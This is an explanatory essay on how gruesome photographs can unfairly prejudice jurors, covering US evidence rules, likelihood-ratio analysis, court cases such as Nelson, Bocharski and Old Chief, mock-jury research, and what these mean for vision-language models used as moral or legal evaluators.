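# How images prejudice moral and legal judgment, and what that means for multimodal AI evaluators

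## What it means for an image to prejudice a judgment

An image prejudices a judgment when it pushes the decision one way for a reason unrelated to the question being decided. Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, adapted a real lawsuit in which a driver lost his leg when a piece of highway guardrail speared his car. Both sides agreed that the guardrail severed the leg but disagreed about whether the manufacturer had knowingly sold an unsafe part. Some mock jurors saw a photograph of the severed leg, and others only read about the injury.

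The photograph is hard to look at, but it is not evidence of what the manufacturer knew. American evidence law has well-developed terms for this kind of problem. Most of them also apply to judgments made outside a courtroom, including those people now ask AI models to make.

### Relevance, stipulation and unfair prejudice

The factfinder is the person or body, such as a judge or jury, that decides what happened in a case. In the guardrail case, the factfinder had to decide whether the company was liable and, if so, how much it owed. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), one of the rules that govern trials in US federal courts, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the outcome more or less probable. This is a low bar, which the rule's advisory committee illustrated with a line from a treatise: "A brick is not a wall." Probative value, which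 the test doesn't measure, is how much the evidence changes the probability of that fact, given the other evidence.

A stipulation is an agreement between the parties that a fact is true, so that nobody has to prove it. The parties in the guardrail case stipulated that the guardrail severed the leg. Further proof of a stipulated fact is still relevant, since the committee's notes say that a fact need not be in dispute. But such proof adds little, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) allows a judge to discount its probative value for that reason.

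Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's probative value. The rule's advisory committee defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often but not always an emotional one.

Evidence can be damaging without being unfairly prejudicial. Smith (2010) points out in *Criminal Evidence*, a guide to North Carolina practice, that everything the prosecution offers to prove guilt is prejudicial to the defense in the ordinary sense of the word. According to the treatise chapter *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, if courts excluded evidence for being damaging, confessions would be among the first evidence excluded. Suppose the plaintiff had found a memo in which the guardrail company's engineers called the part unsafe. The memo would probably hurt the company far more than a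 photograph of a leg, but the company could not call that unfair, because the harm would come from what the memo proves.

Researchers use mock-jury experiments because they cannot easily rerun a real trial with only the photographs changed. Participants, called mock jurors, read or watch a case and give a verdict that has no legal effect. The researchers randomly assign some of them to see the photograph and others to get the same details only in words. If the words cover the same details, a reliable difference between the groups comes from seeing the picture.

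### Probative value as a likelihood ratio

Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, turned the legal definition of relevance into arithmetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* reports that the measure is now in common use. For an image it is:

P(image | fact true) / P(image | fact false)

The top line is the probability that the factfinder would be looking at this image if the disputed fact were true, and the bottom line is the same probability if the fact were false. The result, called the likelihood ratio, fixes how far a rational factfinder should move. It works on odds, where a probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1:

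odds after the image = likelihood ratio × odds before the image

A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, a ratio of one half halves them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them alone.

In Lempert's example, a factfinder thinks a defendant is as likely guilty as not, then learns that the culprit left type A blood at the scene, that the defendant has type A blood, and that half of the possible suspects do too. A guilty defendant would match for certain and an innocent one would match half the time, so the ratio of these probabilities is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The odds of guilt therefore rise from even to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent.

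In another example, the suspects are voters in a very conservative town where one person in ten supports the liberal candidate, and the jurors learn that the defendant does. If liberals are no more prone to the crime than anyone else, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. Learning this may well anger the jurors, but it should not change their estimate.

Like the defendant's politics, the photograph of the leg provides little or no evidence of fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after hearing everything else the factfinder puts the probability that the company knew its part was unsafe at 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3. Medical staff photograph a severed leg because of the injury, without knowing what is in the manufacturer's files. The chance that such a photograph exists and reaches the court is therefore the same, say 0.9, whether or not the company knew. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the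 estimate should stay at 40 percent. If some faint, unnoticed connection made the chance 0.90 when the company knew and 0.88 when it didn't, the ratio would be 1.02 and the estimate would rise to about 40.5 percent, a change that should almost never decide a case.

By comparison, a photograph from the company's own crash tests, taken before the part went on sale, might show the guardrail going straight through a car. If such a picture would turn up in 30 percent of cases where the company knew and 3 percent of cases where it did not, the ratio is 10, and the estimate should rise from 40 percent to 87 percent. The picture would be rare even if the company knew, but that does not weaken it as evidence. *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* (Pandya, 2025) warns students that evidence can be unlikely on both hypotheses and still help to tell them apart.

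The ratio also depends on what evidence the factfinder already has. In a murder example of Lempert's, the defendant's thumbprint is 500 times more likely to be on the gun if the defendant is guilty, so finding it raises the odds of guilt from 1:100 to 5:1. A print of the index finger would have had the same effect on its own, but after the thumbprint it barely changes the odds, because someone who held the gun and left one print would probably have left the other, guilty or not. Similarly, a photograph of an injury adds little if a doctor has already described the injury in full.

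Some scholars reject the likelihood ratio as an account of relevance. *Relevance, probative value, and explanatory considerations* defends the view of the legal theorists Allen and Pardo that evidence is relevant if the offering party's account of events would explain it. Part of the case for this view is that opposing sides often tell stories with features in common. The severed leg, for example, is part of both the plaintiff's story and the company's, so the photograph's likelihood ratio is 1, yet the plaintiff's story does explain the photograph. The dispute probably matters less for identifying prejudice than it seems to, because under either definition a feature that both stories share does not help the factfinder choose between them.

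### The same photograph on a different question

According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, "Relevancy is not an inherent characteristic of any item of evidence" but a relation between the item and the matter that someone wants to prove. So a photograph can be relevant to one question in a trial and irrelevant to another.

If the factfinder holds the guardrail company liable, it must then set damages, and the severity of the injury is directly relevant to the amount. Suppose the parties disagree about how severe the wound was, and a photograph like this one has a 0.8 chance of existing if the plaintiff is right and a 0.2 chance if the company is right. The likelihood ratio is then 4. It falls back toward 1 once a medical expert has described the wound in detail, but the photograph is still evidence about something the factfinder must decide.

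In an Alabama case that Salerno and Phalen describe, the plaintiff offered photographs of his injuries and of a construction crane with his blood on it. The defendant argued that a picture without the blood would have shown the state of the equipment just as well. The state's supreme court approved the photographs because they were relevant to damages. But jurors who see a picture because it is relevant to damages have also seen it when they decide fault. Under Rule 105 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), if a party asks, the judge must restrict the evidence to its proper purpose and tell the jury so. Jurors must then ignore the picture when they decide fault, even though they may use it to set damages.

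### Three things an image can do

An image can add a relevant fact. Smith lists a North Carolina homicide case in which autopsy photographs showed where the wounds were and whether each was an entrance or exit wound. These facts were relevant to the defendant's claim of self-defense, so the photographs could properly influence the verdict.

An image can also make a known fact easier to grasp. The federal committee noted that courts universally accept charts, photographs and views of real estate as an "aid to understanding", even where nobody disputes what they show. Since December 2024, federal Rule 107 has separately covered illustrative aids, which help the factfinder follow the evidence or argument but are not themselves evidence. They stay out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

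A changed verdict is not enough to show that an image was prejudicial. An illustrative aid would be worth nothing to the perfectly rational factfinder in Lempert's formula, who has already extracted everything from the words, but real people have not. A juror who has lost track of which piece of the guardrail hit the car may vote differently after seeing a diagram, and may be right to.

Finally, an image can change the verdict without adding a relevant fact or clearing up a misunderstanding. Lempert models one way this can happen as a change in regret. A factfinder can wrongly find for either side, and the proof they demand depends on how much they would regret each mistake. In an ordinary civil case the two mistakes should count equally, so the plaintiff wins at any probability above 50 percent. Suppose a photograph leaves a juror feeling that wrongly denying the plaintiff compensation would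 be twice as bad as making a blameless company pay. With the juror's estimate still at 40 percent, the expected regret of finding for the plaintiff is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and that of finding for the company is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A juror who wants to minimize regret now finds for the plaintiff, and will do so at any probability above 33 percent, so the photograph has lowered the standard of proof without changing the juror's view of the facts.

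Lempert reserves the word prejudice for this effect, and gives a gruesome photograph (one that shows bodily injury or death in graphic detail) as an example of evidence that could cause it. If jurors instead misjudge the likelihood ratio, treating a 2 as a 20, Lempert calls that an estimation problem. Lempert concedes, however, that emotion might also affect jurors' estimates, which would blur the distinction. The guardrail experiment offers some support for this. Mock jurors who saw the photograph of the leg reported more disgust, and jurors who reported more disgust tended to side with the plaintiff on unrelated arguments, although the photograph had no significant overall effect on verdicts.

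One photograph can do all of these things at once. To isolate the improper part, a researcher needs a neutral description, which states in plain text every decision-relevant fact the image shows, without emotive wording. The prejudicial shift is the change in the verdict when the image replaces that description. The description has to be clear as well as complete, or some of the shift will occur because the image makes the facts easier to understand.

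### When a model gives the verdict

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. It becomes a multimodal evaluator when someone uses it to judge, score or classify a case, a post, a person or another model's answer. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), for example, researchers gave a model an image and a text and asked it to reply with a single letter, meaning either "Not morally wrong" or "Morally wrong".

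Three settings matter most here. A platform may use a VLM to moderate posts, a court or agency may use one to help decide cases with photographs in the file, and developers may use one to grade other models' answers. Which images count as irrelevant depends on the setting. A moderator often has to judge the picture itself, which makes it the main evidence. Each of the 2,566 image–text pairs in the moral-judgment study has a label for whether the wrongdoing lies mainly in the text or mainly in the image.

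Nobody has established that these models have feelings, but a prejudicial shift does not require them. It is a change in the output when the relevant facts stay fixed, and the federal committee's definition of unfair prejudice allows for improper grounds that are not emotional. An image could cause such a shift in at least two ways. Models learn from human material, in which pictures of wounds may often appear beside words of blame, and a model could reproduce that association in a verdict. A model could also extract facts less reliably from a picture than from a sentence, and so in effect judge a slightly different case.

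*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared moral dilemmas presented as text, captions and images, and found that models grew more willing to accept deliberate harm and self-interested action as the format moved from text toward images. Some of that change appeared with captions, which are text, so the images cannot be the whole cause. The models became more permissive, whereas gruesome photographs tend to make mock jurors more punitive, which is a reason not to attribute the result to human-like emotion.

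Experimenters who test a model with irrelevant material must make sure it really is irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) used pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories and pictures that were meant to have almost no bearing on the dilemmas they accompanied. The researchers removed stories about events as extreme as a death in the family, because a bereavement could excuse someone from an ordinary duty, so a model that took it into account might be reasoning correctly.

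## How courts decide whether a disturbing image may be shown

In a US jury trial, the judge decides which images the jury sees. When a party objects to a photograph, the judge often sends the jurors out, looks at it, hears both sides and rules, sometimes before knowing what the defense witnesses will say.

The judge's reasoning is easy to follow in the South Carolina Supreme Court case *State v. Carmie Josette Nelson* (2023) because the two sides disagreed about so little. Someone killed Carmie Nelson's roommate in 2017 with a hammer and a knife. Nelson's husband, Daniel, testified that Nelson had admitted the killing and asked for help cleaning up. Nelson testified that she came out of the shower to find the roommate dead, and that Daniel then held her hostage in the house. The prosecution offered three autopsy photographs. Two were close-ups of the partly decomposed head and neck, with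 the brain visible through the broken skull. The trial judge admitted all three, and the jury convicted Nelson of murder.

### What the judge weighs

The judge first asks what the photograph helps to prove. The prosecution had to show how the victim died and that the killer acted with malice. The pictures of the wounds were evidence of both, so they easily met the low standard of Rule 401.

It also matters whether anyone disputes those facts. Nelson's lawyer told the jury at the outset that the defense agreed about the brutality of the killing, the cause of death and, in general, the weapon, and said, "We disagree about one thing: Who killed her." The prosecution argued that the photographs corroborated Daniel's testimony, but the supreme court found that they gave no insight into who the killer was. The wounds would presumably have looked much the same whichever of the two held the hammer,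 so the likelihood ratio on the disputed question was about 1.

The judge then looks for less inflammatory proof of the same facts. The medical examiner in Nelson's case had drawn a diagram of the injuries during the autopsy. The examiner conceded that the findings would be the same without the pictures, although a picture did "a much better job" of showing the wounds. The supreme court thought an average juror could understand a hammer blow, a cut throat and stab wounds from testimony alone. It treated an earlier child-abuse case differently because the injuries there were internal and the doctor had doubted that jurors would follow the explanation without photographs.

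The judge weighs this value against the danger of unfair prejudice, which depends on how the jury will see the image as well as on what it shows. Smith lists factors that North Carolina courts consider, including a photograph's size, color and level of detail, how the lawyers display it and how many others there are. The factors come from a case in which the trial court let prosecutors show 35 photographs of a murdered mother and children. The prosecutors projected them on a screen, in images more than five feet across, and then had jurors pass glossy prints around one at a time for an hour. The state's supreme court held that the trial court had abused its discretion, even though the judge had told jurors to use the pictures only as illustrations.

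The court saw another danger in Nelson's case. The jurors knew that Daniel was charged only as an accessory after the fact, so Nelson was the only person they could see convicted of the murder.

Finally, the judge weighs the picture's probative value against the danger, and the wording of Rule 403 favors admission. The danger must "substantially" outweigh the probative value, which Smith reads as requiring more than a slight tipping of the scales. The jury therefore sees the picture if the judge thinks the two are about equal, or even if the danger is a little greater. When the danger is much greater, the judge "may" exclude the picture but doesn't have to. A 1977 committee comment published with the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 403. Exclusion of Relevant Evidence*, which has the same test, acknowledges that the rule favors admission. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion,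 Waste of Time [Rule 403]* adds that before excluding anything, a judge should consider whether a lesser remedy, such as an instruction to the jury, would be enough.

The South Carolina Supreme Court unanimously reversed Nelson's conviction even though the rule favors admitting evidence. The photographs proved so little about any disputed issue that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed their value.

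Other courts give much less weight to whether the injuries are disputed. In *State of West Virginia v. James Blaine Waldron*, Chief Justice Albright (2005) dissented from a ruling that upheld the use of five photographs of a shooting victim. Nobody contested the victim's death, the angles of the bullet wounds or the identity of the gunman. The only question was whether the defendant had acted as a lookout or had merely been there, which no picture of the body could show. Albright's argument is close to the one that succeeded in South Carolina, but only one other West Virginia justice joined it. According to Smith, North Carolina courts have allowed close-ups of a murder victim even though the defendant had stipulated to the cause of death.

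### Old Chief and the right to tell a story

Old Chief v. United States (1997) is the leading federal case on how a stipulation affects the balance. It allows judges to discount the value of proof on a conceded point. The case concerned a court record, but judges and scholars have applied its reasoning to images.

After a fight in which someone fired a gun, federal prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault and with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. Old Chief had an earlier conviction for assault causing serious bodily injury. He offered to stipulate that he had a qualifying conviction so that the jury would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, and the trial judge allowed the full record into evidence. The jury convicted Old Chief on every count.

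The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Souter wrote for the majority that relevant evidence is unfairly prejudicial to a criminal defendant when it can tempt jurors to convict for some reason other than "proof specific to the offense charged". In Old Chief's case, jurors might reason that someone who had committed one assault was more likely to have committed another, or they might convict without being sure of his guilt because they thought a bad person deserved punishment anyway.

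The first of these is not a mistake about probability, since a past assault may well be some evidence of a later one. Courts exclude this reasoning partly because they think jurors give it too much weight and it denies the defendant a fair chance to answer the present charge. So unfair prejudice in law includes more than giving weight to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. Gruesome photographs usually raise the second worry, which resembles the lowered standard of proof that Lempert modeled as a change in regret.

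Souter then considered two ways to do this balancing. A judge could treat each piece of evidence as an "island" and weigh only its own value against its own danger. Or the judge could also look at the available substitutes, and discount the value of a risky item when a safer one proves the same point about as well. Souter rejected the first method because it would let a lawyer offer the most inflammatory version of every fact. At worst, the judge would exclude it and the lawyer would use the milder version instead.

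Under the method Souter preferred, a photograph of a wound counts only for what it adds to a clear diagram, much like the second fingerprint in Lempert's example. But a defendant cannot keep out a photograph simply by conceding what it shows. The majority limited its holding to proof of felon status, and said that a judge does not abuse discretion merely by admitting evidence when the prosecution could have used an alternative. It also defended the general rule that prosecutors may choose the evidence they use to prove their case. Souter wrote that "A syllogism is not a story". Concrete evidence can prove several things at once, and it can help jurors face the hard duty of convicting someone. Jurors also expect certain kinds of proof, such as the gun in a gun case, and may hold its absence against the prosecution.

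Felon status was an exception because it lay outside the story. The choice was between two dry statements about a past conviction, and the jury could follow everything Old Chief allegedly did on the day of the shooting without knowing what the earlier crime was. A murder victim's wounds are usually part of the story. Defense lawyers can therefore cite *Old Chief* for its comparison with alternatives, while prosecutors can cite its defense of narrative. In *State of Louisiana v. Brian Anthony Porter* (FindLaw), a dispute over crime-scene photographs, a Louisiana justice took the prosecution's side, writing that the state is entitled to "the moral force of its evidence". The rest of the court declined to take up the case.

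The defense of narrative also complicates the idea that any effect a picture has beyond that of a neutral description is prejudicial. Souter would probably have called part of that effect legitimate, because on this view evidence may properly prove a fact and also "establish its human significance." But a stronger sense of an injury's human significance does not make the defendant more likely to have caused it. The argument is most persuasive when jurors already believe the defendant is guilty but hesitate to say so, and least persuasive in a case like Nelson's, where the only dispute was who the killer was.

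### Photographs that courts allowed and rejected

Nine years before Nelson's appeal, in *State v. Gray* (2014), the South Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the admission of autopsy photographs that were at least as graphic. Kenneth Mack died after two fights moments apart. Henry Gray took part only in the second, so it mattered which fight had killed Mack. One photograph showed Mack's scalp folded down over his face, another his exposed brain, and a third the top of his skull in a gloved hand.

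The pathologist had already used two hand-drawn diagrams, but they showed only the general location of the injuries. The photographs showed heavy bleeding at the back of the head. A witness said that Gray had swept Mack's feet from under him, so that Mack hit his head on the ground. No witness to the first fight had mentioned a blow to the back of the head. The photographs were therefore some evidence of which fight had caused the fatal injury, which the jury had to decide. They were not conclusive, since the pathologist could not say which fight had caused it.

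Gray objected that all the pathologists had agreed about the cause of death. The court replied that the trial judge could not have known they would, because the defense experts had not yet testified. A concession made in an opening statement, as in Nelson's case, therefore helps a defendant more than an agreement that emerges later.

In *State v Phillip Alan Bocharski* (2001), the Arizona Supreme Court ruled differently on photographs from the same set. Phillip Bocharski stood trial for killing Freeda Brown, an 84-year-old neighbor who had at least sixteen stab wounds to the head. The trial judge admitted six photographs. Four showed the discolored body, the face in close-up, the head after the examiner had shaved and washed it, and a cut finger. The other two showed the skull with its top and contents removed and a metal rod running through an opening.

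The supreme court allowed the first four. They mostly concerned facts that the defense did not contest, but the court would not make the state try its case in a "sterile setting". It ruled the two skull photographs inadmissible. The prosecutor had offered them to show the angles of the wounds but never asked a witness about the angles, and the court concluded that their main purpose was to inflame the jury.

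The jurors' reactions did not match the court's distinction. Two jurors showed physical distress at three of the photographs that the court later approved, and one of them seemed to be trying not to hyperventilate. The trial judge watched the jurors closely as they passed around the skull photographs, and noted that they took those "in stride". Rule 403 can allow this mismatch because it weighs how upsetting a picture is against how much it proves. But the court had found that the three approved photographs that evidently upset jurors also proved little that was in dispute.

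In Bocharski, the state's highest court found that the last two photographs met the bare minimum of relevance, so it had to weigh their value as evidence against the risk of prejudice. Salerno and Phalen mistakenly describe the case as a Court of Appeals decision that found the photographs irrelevant.

In *State v. Morris* (1963), decided before the Federal Rules of Evidence existed, the Louisiana Supreme Court heard the appeal of Timothy Morris, who had been sentenced to death for a barroom murder. According to Salerno and Phalen, the court found two black-and-white photographs admissible but not fifteen color ones, because the color photographs served only to inflame the jury.

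The court's later opinions suggest that it rejected the pictures in Morris at least as much for what they showed as for their color. When another defendant relied on Morris, the Louisiana Supreme Court (1970) called it "an unusual case" about color slides of an autopsy performed long after the killing, and added that a repulsive picture is still admissible if it is otherwise relevant. The Louisiana Supreme Court (1976) again described the rejected pictures as autopsy photographs and confirmed that admitting them had been reversible error. Morris is therefore weak authority for a general rule against color, and whether black-and-white prints make jurors less punitive is a question for experiments.

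Plaintiffs in civil cases usually find it easier to get disturbing images admitted, because the severity of an injury is relevant to damages. In the Alabama case about the bloodstained crane, Bucyrus-Erie v. Von Haden (1982), Larry Von Haden sued over an industrial accident, alleging negligence and product liability, according to the case-law site Leagle. A clean photograph of the crane would have shown the condition of the equipment well enough, but not how badly it had hurt Von Haden. In the same year, Salerno and Phalen report, a Louisiana appeals court approved photographs of a plaintiff's burns because they corroborated testimony about how severe the burns were. A defendant who argues for a substitute in such a case has to find one for each purpose the picture serves.

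### What an appeal can correct

Published opinions give a slightly misleading picture of these decisions, because appellate judges ask only whether the trial judge abused a wide discretion, rather than redoing the balancing themselves. Smith explains that in North Carolina, an abuse of discretion is a ruling so arbitrary, or so plainly unsupported by reason, that it could not have been a reasoned decision. Two trial judges could therefore rule in opposite ways on the same photograph, and both rulings could be upheld. When an appellate court upholds the use of a photograph, it often means only that a reasonable judge could have let the jury see it.

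In Bocharski, two of the five justices thought the trial judge had discretion to admit even the skull photographs. One of them, Justice Martone, wrote that appellate courts are badly placed to second-guess such judgments and that murder is "a grisly business".

A conviction may stand even if the trial judge was wrong to admit an image, as long as the error was harmless. The Arizona Supreme Court asked whether it could say beyond a reasonable doubt that the two photographs had not contributed to the jury's actual verdict. This is a stricter test than asking whether some other jury would also have convicted. The court decided that it could, for several reasons. Bocharski had told people about the killing and had given a far-fetched explanation for $500 in cash. The jurors had stayed composed. They had also convicted him of felony murder but not premeditated murder, a distinction the court thought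 an inflamed jury might have missed.

The admissions are the strongest of these reasons. The jurors' composure is weak evidence, because three photographs they had just seen had visibly upset some of them, and a person can be affected without showing it. The choice of felony murder shows that the jurors were paying attention to the law, but not that they would have believed the prosecution's witnesses as readily without the pictures. The court acknowledged that the physical evidence was thin and that those witnesses had histories of substance abuse and mental illness. It upheld the conviction but set aside the death sentence, because funding problems had interfered with Bocharski's case for leniency.

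The harmless error rule can also make it unclear what a case decided about photographs. In *State v. Collins* (2014), the owner of several dogs was on trial after they killed and partly ate a ten-year-old boy. South Carolina's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial solely because the jury had seen seven photographs of the boy's body, but the state's supreme court reinstated the conviction. The supreme court later explained in Nelson's case that most of its members had thought admitting the photographs was a mistake, but two of those members had considered the mistake harmless.

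Prosecutors with strong cases therefore risk little by offering a gruesome photograph they do not need. If the judge wrongly admits it, the strength of the other evidence will tend to make the error harmless. South Carolina's supreme court complained about this in 2010 and urged prosecutors to stop "pushing the envelope" to win victories that were probably already assured. It enforced that warning in Nelson's case in 2023. The South Carolina Court of Appeals (2024), citing Nelson and other recent decisions, agreed with a defendant that a trial judge should have excluded repetitive pictures of a victim's bindings and gruesome pictures of the whole body.

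### Photographs of the victim alive

A pleasant photograph can also prejudice a jury. A family snapshot of a murder victim may arouse sympathy and anger, but it usually doesn't help prove any disputed fact. Under Rule 403 alone, a judge might well exclude it once the defense conceded who the victim was.

Some state legislatures have passed laws that favor admission. Statutes in Oregon and Oklahoma make a photograph of a homicide victim taken before death admissible when the prosecutor offers it to show the victim's general appearance and condition. Oklahoma's statute covers an "appropriate" photograph, which gives the judge some control over which picture the jury sees.

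A victim's appearance is occasionally relevant, for example when a defendant claims to have feared a much larger person. These statutes do not require the victim's appearance to be in dispute. They seem intended more to recognize the victim as a person than to help jurors reach an accurate verdict. A defendant can reasonably object that the jury's job is to decide who committed the crime, and that the victim's face is not evidence of that.

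### Canada and Germany

Canadian judges also control what juries see, but since at least the Supreme Court of Canada's 1991 decision in R. v. Seaboyer, the test has depended on which side offers the evidence. A judge should exclude prosecution evidence if its prejudicial effect outweighs its probative value, but defense evidence only if the prejudicial effect substantially outweighs the value. So if an autopsy photograph's prejudicial effect slightly outweighs its probative value, a Canadian judge should exclude it when the prosecution offers it. An American judge should admit it under Rule 403, which has the same wording for both sides. The Canadian rule reflects the view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

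In Germany, by contrast, professional judges, joined in serious cases by lay judges, hear the evidence and decide the verdict together, so there is no separate jury to shield. The code of criminal procedure obliges the court to seek out all relevant evidence on its own initiative, and the presiding judge normally knows the case file, including any photographs, before the trial begins. German law does exclude some evidence, such as statements the police obtained by force. But excluding a photograph because it is upsetting would usually require the presiding judge to disregard an image he or she had already seen.

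The main check is that the court must explain its verdict in writing, so that a higher court can examine the reasoning. The higher court will notice if a judge cites the horror of the wounds as proof of who inflicted them. It is less likely to notice if the judge found a doubtful witness more convincing after seeing the wounds, and sincerely gives that witness's testimony as the reason for the verdict.

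American judges are in the same position when they sit without a jury or pass sentence. The Arizona Supreme Court noted in Bocharski that, without proof to the contrary, appellate courts presume that a judge passing sentence in a capital case can set aside inflammatory and emotional material. A multimodal evaluator that receives a whole case file is also closer to the German arrangement than to the American jury, because it processes the picture before giving a verdict unless somebody removes it first.

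### Are judges guessing about psychology?

Under Rule 403, judges have to predict how a picture will affect jurors. Salerno and Phalen object that this forces judges to act as "armchair psychologists". They argue that most of the judges' assumptions are untested and that research contradicts many of them.

The image cases contain many such assumptions. In Gray, the South Carolina Court of Appeals rated the danger of the skull photographs as "no more than moderate", partly because the pathologist had explained them in a detached, technical way before the jury saw them. The court cited no evidence that a technical introduction calms jurors, though it may. Justice Martone relied on personal experience to say that jurors "separate the wheat from the chaff". The majority in Old Chief feared that jurors could not do this with a prior conviction, and made its own claims about what jurors expect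 and how they react to gaps in a story. Four years later, *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) treated the Court's picture of the jury as a subject for empirical research.

Judges can fairly answer that they have to rule on the photograph before them whether or not anyone has run the experiment. They also can't predict from an average effect among mock jurors how one picture will affect twelve particular people who have heard weeks of testimony. And even if an experiment showed that a photograph makes jurors more willing to convict, judges would still have to decide whether that willingness is an improper bias or the sense of human significance that Souter defended.

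The objection is still strong where judges make factual claims about jurors. Researchers can test whether a calm introduction weakens a photograph's effect, whether jurors who look composed are unaffected, and whether a picture adds anything once a witness has described the wounds. A judge who is wrong about the risk of prejudice may exclude useful evidence, or may let a jury convict someone because of a picture that has no bearing on who committed the crime.

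## Whether gruesome photographs change verdicts

Gruesome photographs make mock jurors slightly more likely to convict on average, but the results vary widely between experiments. In one experiment, the conviction rate was more than 30 percentage points higher among people who saw the photographs than among people who saw none. In another, which had over four times as many participants, the photographs barely changed the conviction rate.

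Results vary partly because comparison groups see different things. If those participants only read or hear about the injuries, a difference in verdicts might come from the gore or simply from seeing a picture. If they see a neutral photograph instead, gore is the more likely explanation. The comparison with words is relevant when a defense lawyer wants to exclude every photograph, and the comparison with neutral photographs is relevant when the lawyer proposes a milder one.

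### The early experiments

Salerno and Phalen summarize the earliest experiments, which were about civil claims. In 1976, Oliver and Griffitt showed some participants graphic photographs of a plaintiff's injured hand and gave others the details only in words. The photographs did not change how negligent participants thought the defendant had been, but they increased the share willing to award damages. In 1982, Whalen and Blanchard used a case about a child who had fallen, twisted a leg badly and bled heavily. Participants who saw photographs of the child awarded more money than those who learned the details without photographs.

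These results roughly follow the legal distinction between fault and damages. But the comparison groups already knew what the injuries were. The pictures may have conveyed something about severity that the words missed, or made participants more generous for a reason unrelated to severity.

Later civil experiments don't show the same pattern. In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's *Mock juror decision making in a civil negligence trial* (2011), photographs of a girl with a bleeding head wound after a car hit her made participants more likely to find the defendant liable. In Salerno and Phalen's guardrail experiment, with 211 participants, the photograph of the severed leg had no effect on damages and no overall effect on the verdict. Salerno and Phalen also point out that the three earlier experiments all used undergraduates, and that the two oldest date from a time when psychologists worried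 less about small samples.

Most of the other research concerns murder trials. Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff (1997) drew attention to the subject with an experiment in *Impact of Graphic Photographic Evidence on Mock Jurors' Decisions*. They gave 120 Canadian students a murder case with gruesome photographs in color, gruesome photographs in black and white, or none. Students who saw the gruesome photographs were nearly twice as likely to convict as those who didn't, according to *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making* (Nemeth, 2002), a Louisiana State University dissertation that tried to replicate the result.

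Experiments have not settled whether color matters, though some readers of the Louisiana case *State v. Morris* assume it does. Salerno found in 2017 that color photographs of a murder victim increased convictions, while the same photographs in black and white did not. In the guardrail experiment, color did not significantly affect participants' emotions or verdicts.

### Neutral photographs raised convictions too

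Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied the pictures and the words separately. Their 102 participants, all psychology students, read about a murder. They saw gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none, and the written evidence either described the wounds in detail or did not. A press release from the University of New South Wales, *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007), gives the conviction rates:

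| Photographs | Convicted |
|---|---|
| Gruesome | 41.2% |
| Neutral | 38.2% |
| None | 8.8% |

The gruesome wording changed neither the students' emotions nor the conviction rate.

The result for neutral photographs is hard to explain by emotion alone. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025), a systematic review of research on emotion and gruesome evidence, reports that the gruesome photographs in this experiment caused more disgust than neutral photographs or none. Yet the students who saw neutral photographs convicted almost as often as those who saw gruesome ones. If disgust had produced the convictions, their rate should have been close to the 8.8 percent among students who saw no photographs.

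Anger at the defendant is a slightly better possible explanation. Students who saw gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant than students who saw none, and angrier students convicted more often. But anger could explain the neutral group's verdicts only if the neutral photographs had made students almost as angry as the gruesome ones.

*The influence of gruesome evidence on juror emotion and decision making*, a dissertation based on four mock-trial studies with undergraduates, concludes that both neutral and gruesome photographs can have an effect. Perhaps any photograph makes a crime easier to imagine, or makes the prosecution's case look better documented. Some of the effect might be legitimate, if a picture helped students who had trouble following the written evidence.

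But the experiment is too small to show that gore made no difference. If the three photograph groups were the same size, each had 34 students, and the percentages correspond to 14, 13 and 3 convictions. The gruesome and neutral groups would then differ by one student's vote. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with gruesome photographs raising the conviction rate by about 26 points compared with neutral ones, or lowering it by about 20.

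The small numbers also weaken the claim that made the research widely known. According to the press release, gruesome pictures or descriptions can make a juror as much as five times as likely to vote guilty. Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007) repeated the figure to practicing lawyers. The figure is close to the ratio of 41.2 percent to 8.8 percent, but the 8.8 percent appears to be three students. If two more students in that group had voted guilty, the ratio would have fallen below three. The descriptions had no effect in this experiment, although the dissertation concluded that verbal evidence may sometimes bias jurors toward conviction.

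Bright argued in the press release that courts should exclude gruesome evidence. The experiment gives more support to excluding photographs altogether than to replacing a gruesome one with a milder one, because these students convicted nearly as often with the milder photographs as with the gruesome ones. A judge who follows *Old Chief* and compares a risky exhibit with its substitutes might therefore take too much reassurance from a less bloody picture.

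### The average effect is small

*Impact of Gruesome Photographic Evidence on Legal Decisions* (Grady, Reiser, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis, which combines separate studies to estimate an average effect. As van Doorn and colleagues report, it found that guilty verdicts were more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, but the effect was small. The effect was larger when the comparison group saw no photographs. So the gore seems to matter, and having any photograph probably does too.

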